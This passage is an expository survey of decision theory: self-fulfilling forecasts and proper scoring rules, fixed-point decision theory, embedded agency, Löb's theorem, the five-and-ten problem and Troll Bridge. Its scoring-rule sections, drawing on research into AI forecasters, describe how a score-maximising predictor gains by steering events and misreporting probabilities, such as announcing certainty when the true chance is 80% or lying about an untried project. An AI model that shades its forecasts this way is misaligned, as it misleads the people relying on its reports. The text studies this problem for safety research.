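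Boeken and colleagues instead recommend a separate forecast for each decision the policymakers might take. The forecaster announces that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The policymakers choose distancing, and the forecast is correct. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

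Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that finding a correct forecast, even if one exists, requires knowing the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast. Suppose an event has a chance of 0.9 − 0.5p if everyone believes the announced probability p. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.5p gives a correct forecast of 0.6. If only half the public believes it and the chance is 0.9 − 0.25p, the correct forecast is 0.72.

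In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each error. Suppose enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy. Then a forecaster who can predict correctly in private can also do so in public, even without knowing how many people believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, reached a more pessimistic result for a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

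### The best score and the correct forecast

A common way to reward forecasters is the quadratic score. The forecaster pays a penalty of (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has chance q, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures the uncertainty of the event itself. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the error, so the best forecast is p = q. A scoring rule is strictly proper if this honest forecast is always the unique best one.

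If the forecast does affect the event, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable. Let e be the forecast that the public heard. In the two-place notation,

V(p, e) = −(R(e) − p)² − R(e)(1 − R(e)).

If e is held fixed, the best response is p = R(e), so a self-consistent forecast is correct. In the example with R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, that forecast is 0.6. If e instead changes with p, so that e = p, the expected penalty is 0.9 − 2.3p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 0.575.

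| Announced probability | True chance | Squared error | Uncertainty of the event | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| 0.575 | 0.6125 | 0.0014 | 0.2373 | 0.2388 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.65 | 0.575 | 0.0056 | 0.2444 | 0.25 |

The forecaster announces 0.575, accepting an error of almost four percentage points, because this moves the event's chance away from one half, where the event would be hardest to predict.

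The error can be much larger when forecasts are self-fulfilling. If a forecast of p makes the chance of the event 0.4 + 0.4p, the correct forecast is two thirds. But the expected penalty is 0.4 − 0.4p + 0.2p², which keeps falling until p = 1, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing that the event is certain, although its true chance is then 80%.

### Looking for a better scoring rule

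In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask whether a different scoring rule would solve this problem. They are interested in AI systems that only make forecasts, which some researchers consider safer than systems that pursue goals of their own. But a forecasting system that maximises its score has a reason to influence events.

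For an event that either happens or doesn't, any proper scoring rule has an expected score of the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a convex function and g is its slope. Substituting R(p) for q and differentiating gives the effect of a small increase in the forecast:

g′(p)(R(p) − p) + R′(p)g(p).

The first term is the effect on accuracy, and the second is the effect of changing the event. At a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the first term is zero, so the forecast can have the best score only if the second is also zero. This happens only if a small change in the forecast wouldn't affect the event, or if g(p) is zero, which for the quadratic score happens only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, under mild conditions on the draw, the probability that either condition holds at such a forecast is zero.

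The same formula limits the error. For the quadratic score, the best forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½).

In the first example this is −0.5 × 0.075 = −0.0375, as in the table. If raising the forecast by one point never changes the event's chance by more than L points, the error is at most L/2. The self-fulfilling example reaches this limit, with L = 0.4 and an error of 0.2.

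With two possible outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a rule in which g grows exponentially with p. But the stakes then differ enormously between forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine paying an expert millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near two thirds and a few cents for accurate forecasts near one half. They prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses of a given strength.

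They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using the quadratic score and 948 random linear responses. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. A forecast that is seven percentage points too high for one outcome and seven too low for another is off by about this much. Because the responses were arbitrary, the result shows that large errors are easy to produce but doesn't show how often they would occur in practice.

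Conditional forecasts create another opportunity to mislead. Suppose a firm asks an expert about two projects and launches the one she rates higher. One has a 60% chance of success and the other has a 10% chance. If she is honest, the firm launches the better project and her expected penalty is 0.24. If she says the better project has no chance, the firm launches the other and her expected penalty is 0.09. The firm never tries the project she lied about, so nobody can check that forecast against an outcome.

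Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules and suggest two ways around it. The firm can pay the expert according to how well the chosen project does, with a smaller payment for accuracy. Or it can score only the gap between the forecast p and the true chance R(p), leaving out the uncertainty of the event. For example, if the same forecast leads to two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) averages (R(p) − p)², which is lowest when the forecast is correct, but a single election doesn't provide two such outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between several experts. An expert then has less reason to steer the firm towards a predictable project, since that makes her rivals' task easier too.

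### Training without rewarding influence

Another approach is to keep the quadratic score but change how the forecaster improves it. In the formula for the effect of a small increase in p, the term R′(p)g(p) rewards the forecaster for influencing the event. If training ignores this term, only g′(p)(R(p) − p) remains, which for the quadratic score is zero only when the forecast is correct.

Ordinary training often has this effect without anyone planning it. A model makes a forecast, observes the outcome and, treating that outcome as given, adjusts its forecast towards what would have scored better. In the example with R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, a model that announces 0.575 sees the event happen 61.25% of the time, so on average the adjustments raise its forecast until it reaches 0.6.

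Treutlein and Hudson prove that small steps of this kind, taken with exact probabilities instead of sampled outcomes, converge to a correct forecast if they start close enough to it and the slope of R at that forecast is below 1. They also show that a forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero only if its average prediction error does. Regret here is the gap between the forecaster's score and the score it would have expected on the same events if it had announced the true probabilities that its own forecasts produced. The equilibrium price in a prediction market is also close to a correct forecast when each trader has little weight, because no trader can gain much by influencing the event.

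Other training methods do account for the forecast's influence. A learner could try many forecasts and record the average score of each. Because the public responds to the announced number, these averages are diagonal payoffs, and the learner ends up announcing 0.575. Policy gradients can have the same result, as can a search over training methods that keeps the one with the best total score, even if each of those methods ignores the forecast's influence.

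Treutlein and Hudson connect this with the philosophical debate. If a causal decision theorist believes that her forecast is correlated with the event's chance but doesn't cause it, only correct forecasts are ratifiable for her. An evidential decision theorist would choose the forecast with the best score on the diagonal.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

There may be several correct forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper announces the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the true chance is

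R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each be correct if announced. With the quadratic score, 10% and 90% have the same expected penalty of 0.09, though depositors would much prefer 10%. Announcing that a run is certain gets the best score and makes the true chance of a run 94.6%.

A correct forecast can have the worst possible score. Suppose each student's chance of graduating always equals the chance that the school announces. Announcing 50% for everyone is correct, but the expected penalty is 0.25, higher than for any other forecast. Announcing 100% is also correct, and because every student then graduates, the penalty is zero. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can pass every test of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

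Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of AI agents, proposed a rule he named fixed-point decision theory, in which the agent uses its goals to choose among correct beliefs. Abram Demski later wrote it up in more detail. For any probabilities p that the agent might hold, let b(p) be the probabilities that would be accurate if it held p. The agent considers only beliefs for which b(p) = p and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a patient's chance of recovering after a placebo depends on her confidence in the same way as the bank run depends on the forecast. A belief that her chance is 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct if she held it, so under this rule she should believe 90%.

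An agent can't simply choose whichever belief has the best consequences, accurate or not. A newspaper that only wanted to prevent a run could announce 0% without believing it, and the announcement would reduce the chance of a run to 8.1%. But an agent that chose to believe 0% because doing so would make the chance 8.1% would really believe 8.1%. That belief would make the chance 9.3%, and further revisions would lead back to 10%.

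### How belief choice becomes ordinary maximisation

Fixed-point decision theory can also replace the usual account of how an agent chooses an action. Suppose the agent always acts as it believes it will, so if it believes it will one-box with probability p, it does so with probability p. Then b(p) = p for every p, so every mixture of actions is a fixed point and meets the accuracy requirement. The agent only has to find the mixture with the highest expected payoff.

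In an ordinary decision, the expected payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its actions, so no mixture beats the best single action. The traveller with three fares therefore believes she will take the $290 flight, and she takes it. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who knows the agent's probabilities, the payoff is 5 + 5p, so the agent believes it will one-box and does so. In both cases, the rule gives the same answer as maximising the diagonal payoff.

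This fixed-point condition is much weaker than self-consistency. It requires only that the agent's expectation of its own action be accurate, so it allows one-boxing.

Demski points out that an agent of this kind needs no separate list of actions, because any part of the world that follows the agent's beliefs counts as an action. An example is a motor that runs whenever the agent is confident enough that it will. The agent must still learn which parts of the world do this.

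### Beliefs that are hard to learn or hold

The theory assumes that b is continuous so that a fixed point must exist. The statement "the agent gives this statement a probability below one half" seems to violate this assumption. It is true if the agent's probability is below one half and false otherwise, so no probability is accurate. Demski answers that b describes the agent's own beliefs, and that continuity can reflect its limited knowledge of itself. Suppose b falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the agent's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Then 0.5 is a fixed point, but it is hard for the agent to stay at, because if its probability is 0.001 too high, the accurate probability falls by 0.05.

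A self-fulfilling response can also have an unstable fixed point. In the bank example, a forecast of 60% is correct, but a forecast of 61% makes the true chance about 61.2%, so the forecast seems too low. If the newspaper keeps correcting it, the forecast ends up at 90%, or at 10% if it starts slightly below 60%. Demski argues that an agent can probably learn the stable fixed points but not the unstable ones, even though an unstable one may be the best available.

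A stable fixed point can also be hard to find. Suppose the patient is unsure how her confidence affects her recovery and considers two hypotheses, the true one and a false one on which her chance of recovery is always halfway between her current belief and 10%. If she averages the two and gives the false one a weight of just 7%, the fixed points at 60% and 90% disappear, and she has to believe 10%. She then recovers 10% of the time, as both hypotheses predict, so she never gets evidence against the false one.

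Any learner can miss an option that it never tries, but this agent can't explore as freely as an ordinary learner because it can't try out a belief that it considers inaccurate. A forecaster could break the rule and shade its forecasts towards good outcomes, for example by reporting 10% fewer expected bank runs. The forecasts would then no longer be honest probabilities, and its audience may learn to adjust the numbers back up.

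### Believing something because it will be true

In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined what an agent should believe if it cares only about accuracy and its beliefs affect the facts. In one of her cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so any level of confidence matches the chance. With confidence x, his expected quadratic penalty is x(1 − x), which is lowest at 0 and 1. If Bob cares only about accuracy, he should therefore be certain, but certainty of success and certainty of failure are equally good. Fixed-point decision theory also counts his desire to reach the other side, so it recommends certainty of success.

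Another case tests whether an agent may believe something false in order to be right about other things. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's confidence that the first child is there. If she is certain the first child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and her total expected penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain the first child is not there, she is wrong about that but can be certain that all ten will come out, so her total penalty is 1.

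Causal reasoning doesn't help Emily, because her belief causes what the children do. It does help in a related case, where Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague accused of embezzlement is guilty. If he predicted that she would believe him guilty, he has already tampered with the files, and changing her mind now can't restore them. Greaves found that a form of causal decision theory for beliefs handles most of her cases well, but that no such theory gives the intuitive answer in all of them. She took this as evidence that rational belief is not simply a matter of choosing beliefs for their effect on accuracy.

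Under fixed-point decision theory, an agent compares consequences only among accurate options, which gives the intuitive answer for Emily. The child is there whatever she believes, so her only accurate option is to be certain of it and to give each of the others an even chance of coming out. She may not deny what she sees, even though doing so would make other facts easier to predict, because the denial would be false. Bob may choose to be confident because being confident makes him right.

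## Finding the payoff function when the agent is part of the world

Anyone looking at Newcomb's problem from outside can write down what each action pays, but an agent inside the problem may have nobody to do this for it. If the agent is a program, and the world is a larger program that runs it, the agent has to work out for itself how the result depends on its action.

### A world without an input

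Instead of a payoff function U(a), the agent here has only the world itself, a program U() that takes no input and always returns the same number. The agent is another program without input, A(), which runs somewhere inside U(). With Nozick's amounts, Newcomb's problem looks like this, where 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

```
U():
    box = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    return box if A() = 1, otherwise box + 1,000
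```

The agent can read the text of both U() and its own program, A(), but U() takes no argument for the agent's choice. One could even replace each A() in U() with the full text of the agent's program, so that the name A no longer appears there.

On the forum LessWrong, where much of this work first appeared, one participant asked why the agent doesn't rewrite U() as U′(A), a function that takes the agent as its input. The agent could then substitute each possible action and compare the results without proving anything about itself. This does remove the self-reference. The reply was that the same world allows many rewrites, which lead to different choices. One version of U′ ignores its input and repeats the code of U(), so every action seems to give the same payoff. And if a world contains the agent and a slightly altered but equivalent copy, a rewrite that treats only one of them as the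 input would lead the agent to betray its copy.

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, shows how this goes wrong in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs a program B(), which always returns the same answer as A() but has a quite different text. Someone then hands the agent this function:

```
U'(a):
    box = 1,000,000 if B() = 1, otherwise 0
    return box if a = 1, otherwise box + 1,000
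```

The function is accurate in the sense that U′(A()) always equals U(). But it holds the contents of the box fixed while a varies, so two-boxing looks better by $1,000. The agent needs the payoff of each action with the box contents that go with that action. Nesov therefore advises against relying on an explicit input, even when the problem supplies one. The agent should instead substitute its own program for that input and work out every dependence from the program text.

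### Searching for proofs

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev 2010) describes an agent that works out its payoffs by searching for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u". It then takes the action with the largest u it has found. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove from the text of U() alone that one-boxing gives 1,000,000 and two-boxing gives 1,000, so it one-boxes. If the predictor runs B() instead of A(), the agent also has to prove that A() and B() always agree. It doesn't need a list of its copies, because proving a statement about the payoff requires finding them.

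The agent is deterministic, so it takes only one action, and any "if-then" statement that assumes it takes a different one has a false premise. In formal logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. If the agent one-boxes, "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 7" are therefore both true.

Slepnev's agent is safe as long as it can't prove the second statement. If it proved both, it could infer that two-boxing leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows, including a payoff of a billion for two-boxing. Given room for these extra steps, the agent would find that proof and two-box. The formal system would then have proved something false, which is impossible if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.

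The protection comes from what the agent can prove, because checking only whether statements are true is too weak a test. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined an agent that relies on estimated probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose U() returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but the estimator assigns 99% probability to both "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are now true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1, so checking whether they are true would reveal no error.

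### Proving that $10 is worth nothing

A misleading statement of this kind is called a spurious counterfactual if the agent can prove it. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible, so U() returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss an agent that works as follows:

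```
A():
    search for a proof of a statement of the form
        "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y"
        in which x is greater than y
    if the search finds one, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes the $5, even though $10 is better.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S. Surprisingly, this means the system can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can prove the statement itself. When S is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

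Now let S be "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. The search then finds a proof that favours the $5, so A() = 5.
3. U() returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A() is not 10, so the second half of S is true because its condition is false.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

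Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the text of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out. The search then finds a proof of S and the agent takes the $5, which makes the statement about the $10 true. The logic contains no mistake, and a longer search doesn't help because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* attributes the failure to a simpler rule implicit in the agent's code, "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I take it", which applies whether or not $5 is the better choice. A proof that the agent will take the $5 would be self-fulfilling, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

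### The order of the search

This agent is lopsided because only a proof in favour of the $5 can change what it does. A fairer agent would look for a proof of each bill's payoff and take the better bill. If it tries short proofs first, it soon finds the obvious ones and takes the $10.

That depends on the obvious proofs being the short ones. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, adds a long calculation to the part of U() that returns 10. This lengthens the honest proof but barely affects the spurious one, which can ignore that part of the program. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the correct bill for the wrong reason. ("UDT" is updateless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.)

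In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when a fair agent fails. For each action, his agent tests the possible payoffs one at a time and records the first one it can prove. It checks whether a proof exists using a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any search will end. The agent also knows the order in which it tests the payoffs.

Suppose the agent tests a payoff of 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could prove anything about what would happen if it did. It would then record payoffs of 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. So if the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, it won't. Because the agent can prove this conditional, Löb's theorem implies that it can also prove that it won't take the $10. The agent must know its search order to prove the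 conditional, because otherwise it couldn't infer that it will act on the proof that the $10 yields 0.

Suppose the agent considers payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 possible and takes the $10 if the recorded payoffs are equal. Benson-Tilsen's theorem then gives the following choices.

| First payoff tested for the $5 | 0 tested first for the $10 | 5 tested first for the $10 | 10 tested first for the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
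| 0 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |
| 5 | Takes $5 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |
| 10 | Takes $5 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |

The agent makes this error only if it tests the worst payoff first for the better bill and a higher payoff first for the other.

### Doing what one can prove one won't do

Suppose the agent tests a payoff of 10 first for the $10 bill. If it found a proof that it won't take this bill, it would record a payoff of 10 and take the bill. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound system contains no such proof. Benson-Tilsen shows more generally that an agent that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs can guarantee the best result only by testing the highest payoff first for every action.

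In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the payoff it is testing, so it ranks actions by the best payoff it can prove for each. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) describes a variant that looks for proofs that an action yields at least u. If the proof system is sound, the agent receives at least the amount it has proved for the action it takes.

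Nesov had already proposed a more direct repair, the chicken rule. In the version that Slepnev presents in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the agent first looks for an action that it can prove it won't take. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. Otherwise, it looks for the payoff of each action and chooses the best.

In Newcomb's problem, the text of U() is enough to prove the two correct payoffs. Suppose the system also proved that one-boxing yields 42. From this and the correct payoff of 1,000,000, it could prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The chicken rule would then make the agent one-box, so the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent one-boxes.

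Both repairs solve the five-and-ten problem by keeping the agent from proving in advance that it will reject an action that might be best. But Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and he doesn't know whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the chicken rule.

The method also requires the agent to prove a payoff for every action it needs to compare, which is often impossible when the world involves chance. No real agent has a halting oracle, so a practical version has to limit its search. Slepnev calls that limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines what it should be.

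Soares and Fallenstein raise a deeper worry, that the best-payoff-first procedure doesn't determine in general what would happen if a program returned something else. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to find out what a program that always returns Low should have done. The program provably doesn't return Med, so the system can prove that returning Med would have yielded 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med, even though High is better. Soares and Fallenstein also ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent. An agent that applies the procedure to itself avoids the error and finds its best action, because its conclusion determines what it does, and so a proof that it won't take some action can lead it to take that action.

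### Trying the other action

Most agents reason with probabilities rather than proofs. If such an agent is certain it will take the $5, its payoff conditional on taking the $10 is undefined, as with the $1 and $100 bills. A little uncertainty might seem to solve this problem, since a real agent can never be sure that its hardware will work.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why it isn't. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right would mean it had a serious malfunction, so it expects that path to end badly and keeps going left. The payoff conditional on going right is now defined, but it is the payoff a damaged agent would get. People can reason this way without harm. Someone who always takes the $10 may feel that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this absurd prediction only supports the choice she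 should make anyway. The reasoning causes harm when an agent is already taking the $5 and has absurd predictions about the $10.

Garrabrant constructs such a case in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. Suppose one trader has most of the money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent relies on the market's probabilities, so it takes the $5. The bet is void because the agent didn't take the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. In a problem this simple, one can prevent the error by requiring the market's probabilities to agree with what has already been proved. Garrabrant uses the example to illustrate decisions that are too complicated for such proofs.

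If the agent explores, it sees that taking the $10 yields $10, the trader loses its bets, and the agent takes the $5 in only a small fraction of rounds. This fixes the five-and-ten problem for an agent that faces it repeatedly, though exploring could be disastrous if one of the actions is dangerous.

Another difficulty is that an action can have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a rule. Garrabrant adds a predictor that has the same beliefs as the agent and rewards it for being expected to take the $5. Suppose the reward is $100 times the probability that the predictor gives to the agent taking the $5. An agent that reliably takes the $5 gets $105, and one that reliably takes the $10 gets $10. But the predictor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so the reward in any given round is the same whichever action the agent takes, and the $10 yields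 $5 more. By exploring, the agent learns to compare payoffs within one column, as the learners of Bell and colleagues did, and it settles on the $10, the self-consistent choice.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might benefit from a single random theft, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but wouldn't be hired if they were the kind of person who steals.

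In the discussion of Slepnev's halting-oracle post, a commenter suggested using randomness only in the calculation. The agent would imagine a small chance that some random program had replaced it, and ask what happens when that program takes the other action. The answer depends on what the replacement covers, so to get the right one, the agent must already know which parts of the world should change together. Suppose the agent two-boxes in Newcomb's problem and there is a 2% chance of a replacement that picks each action equally often. If one replacement covers both the agent and the predictor's copy of it, the box is always full when the agent one-boxes, and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. If the two are replaced independently, the box is full in only 1% of the cases where the agent one-boxes, so one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

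### Treating the action as an outside input

An agent can also avoid the self-reference by reasoning about slightly modified copies of itself. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that, for each action, the agent consider a copy that is identical except that it immediately takes that action when it faces the present decision. The agent then tries to prove which copy would do best. Since each copy's action is written into its code, a proof about that action can't be self-fulfilling, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails. The copy that takes the $10 does best because it gets $10, so the agent takes the $10.

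Benson-Tilsen agrees that a similar method evaluates actions correctly if the world responds in the same way to all agents that act alike. He studies the harder method to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves.

The substitution brings back the problem of choosing among rewrites. If U() calls the agent by name in both lines, replacing A() throughout changes both the prediction and the act, and the agent one-boxes. If the predictor runs B() instead, replacing A() does not change the prediction, and the agent two-boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. One could replace B() too, but only after discovering that it matters. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that someone who can find every instance of the agent in the world has already solved the problem.

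Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that correct answers to decision problems seem easy from outside because the person who states the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, leaving a place where other agents could be substituted. An agent inside the world can't observe that division.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule can itself lead an agent into error. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents an example based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or stay where it is, for 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason. In the first version, the troll does this if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, which protects it in the five-and-ten problem. But Peano arithmetic also supports the following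 argument:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent can prove that staying yields 0, so it would cross only if it had also proved a payoff of 0 or 10 for crossing.
3. It has then proved two different payoffs for an action it actually takes, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
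5. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10.

The agent doesn't cross, although the bridge is safe if arithmetic is consistent. Demski accepts that an agent acting only on proofs can't be expected to cross, since it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. He objects to its certainty that crossing would end in an explosion, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

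The mistake is worse in a probabilistic version. This agent maximises its expected payoff, gives probability zero to anything it can refute, and follows a form of the chicken rule: it crosses if it is certain that it won't. If the agent crosses because of this rule, the troll blows up the bridge. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't weigh a small risk of an explosion against the gain of 10, as one would expect. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its payoff by only a millionth of a unit.

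Exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the argument from Löb's theorem and stop. An ordinary reinforcement learner that initially expects crossing to be good keeps crossing, because it doesn't reason about proofs.

The later versions, in which the troll punishes reasons, can reasonably be excluded from the "fair" problems to which Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims. In the first version, however, the payoff depends only on the agent's act and on a fact about arithmetic. A commenter defends the agent's reasoning in that version by arguing that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replies that a chess player considering an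 unusual move should work out what it leads to before concluding that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise, she might avoid a good move just because it looks mad, even though her avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

Eisenstat's example was originally a test of a different repair, which uses proof lengths to separate serious hypotheticals from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* applies it to a conjecture of this kind by Garrabrant. The conjecture gives an action a payoff of 0 for the same bad reason, namely that the agent would take that action if its theory were inconsistent.

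In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests giving up the search for one correct procedure and treating an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it took an action as subjective, like its probabilities. These beliefs have to meet only a few coherence conditions. The agent may prove the implication "if I cross, I get −10" and still expect a good result from crossing. A proof that crossing is bad then no longer guarantees that the agent stays, so the argument fails at that step. But for the theory to be useful, the coherence conditions have to rule out the belief that the $10 would yield nothing, which is also a belief about an action the agent doesn't take.

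### The missing theory of dependence

Functional decision theory assumes the agent already has a graph of what depends on the output of its decision procedure. With the right graph, the five-and-ten problem is trivial, because an output of 10 leads to a payoff of 10. An agent that has only the text of U() would first have to construct the graph.

Soares and Fallenstein say this would require the agent to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, even if someone had translated it into a different programming language or disguised it. The agent would also need to represent partial dependence. For example, if an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph should connect the opponent's act to both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. Other programs may be correlated with the agent's without referring to it, for example because they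 use a rough model of its behaviour. Nobody has a general rule for how a change in one program's output should affect the others.

The difficulty is that the agent has to imagine a mathematical impossibility. Supposing that a deterministic program returns something other than its actual output is like supposing that 7 is even. Some impossible suppositions still seem to have sensible consequences. Soares and Fallenstein observe that one can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. That description would still seem right if somebody proved that P and NP differ. Formal logic can't explain why, because in it any conclusion follows from a falsehood.

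Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose something impossible. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes the $10. This is possible, since such agents could exist even if they don't follow functional decision theory. The change would avoid the contradiction but still leave open what else to change along with the agent, such as the output of the predictor's program B().

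Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to have the agent learn the dependence from experience. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, they study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they observe. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. The most general version of the agent considers simpler universes more probable. Two similar programs take less text to describe together than two unrelated ones, so even before it has seen any evidence, this agent expects similar programs to behave similarly. Meulemans and colleagues prove that its beliefs always include some statistical dependence between its own policy and its environment. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent could come to treat its own choice as evidence of what B() returns, without anyone drawing a graph.

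This is progress on recognising copies and near-copies, but the agent now considers what its action is evidence for rather than what depends on its output. Meulemans and colleagues accept this and argue that evidential reasoning is rational for such agents. Anyone who thinks the homeowner should refuse to pay after receiving the termite letter will also want to distinguish correlations that should affect the decision from those that shouldn't. The five-and-ten problem also remains. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent's predictions converge to the truth about what actually happens. But an agent that never takes the $10 gets no data on what the $10 would yield, so this convergence alone can't correct a false belief about it.

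*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a similar change to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment but is not part of any of them. The modified agent, "joint AIXI", uses one distribution to predict both its observations and its actions. Researchers had usually assumed that this obvious approach fails, but had not proved it. The paper presents both positive and negative results. Useful guarantees about the agent's own actions are hard to obtain, so the analysis considers the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen them.

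## Agents that predict one another by simulation

An agent that can read another program's text can predict its output by running it, without proving anything about it. This fails, however, if the other program works by running the agent. The program "choose" was sure to finish because its payoff function V was a table. If V has to run another agent, argmax still doesn't require a forecast of the first agent's own choice, but the other agent may need that forecast and may try to get it by running the first agent again.

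### Two programs that run each other

Caspar Oesterheld describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Each of two players can either take $1, which counts as defecting, or give the other player $3, which counts as cooperating.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

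Defecting earns a player $1 more whatever the other does, yet two cooperators get $3 each and two defectors only $1.

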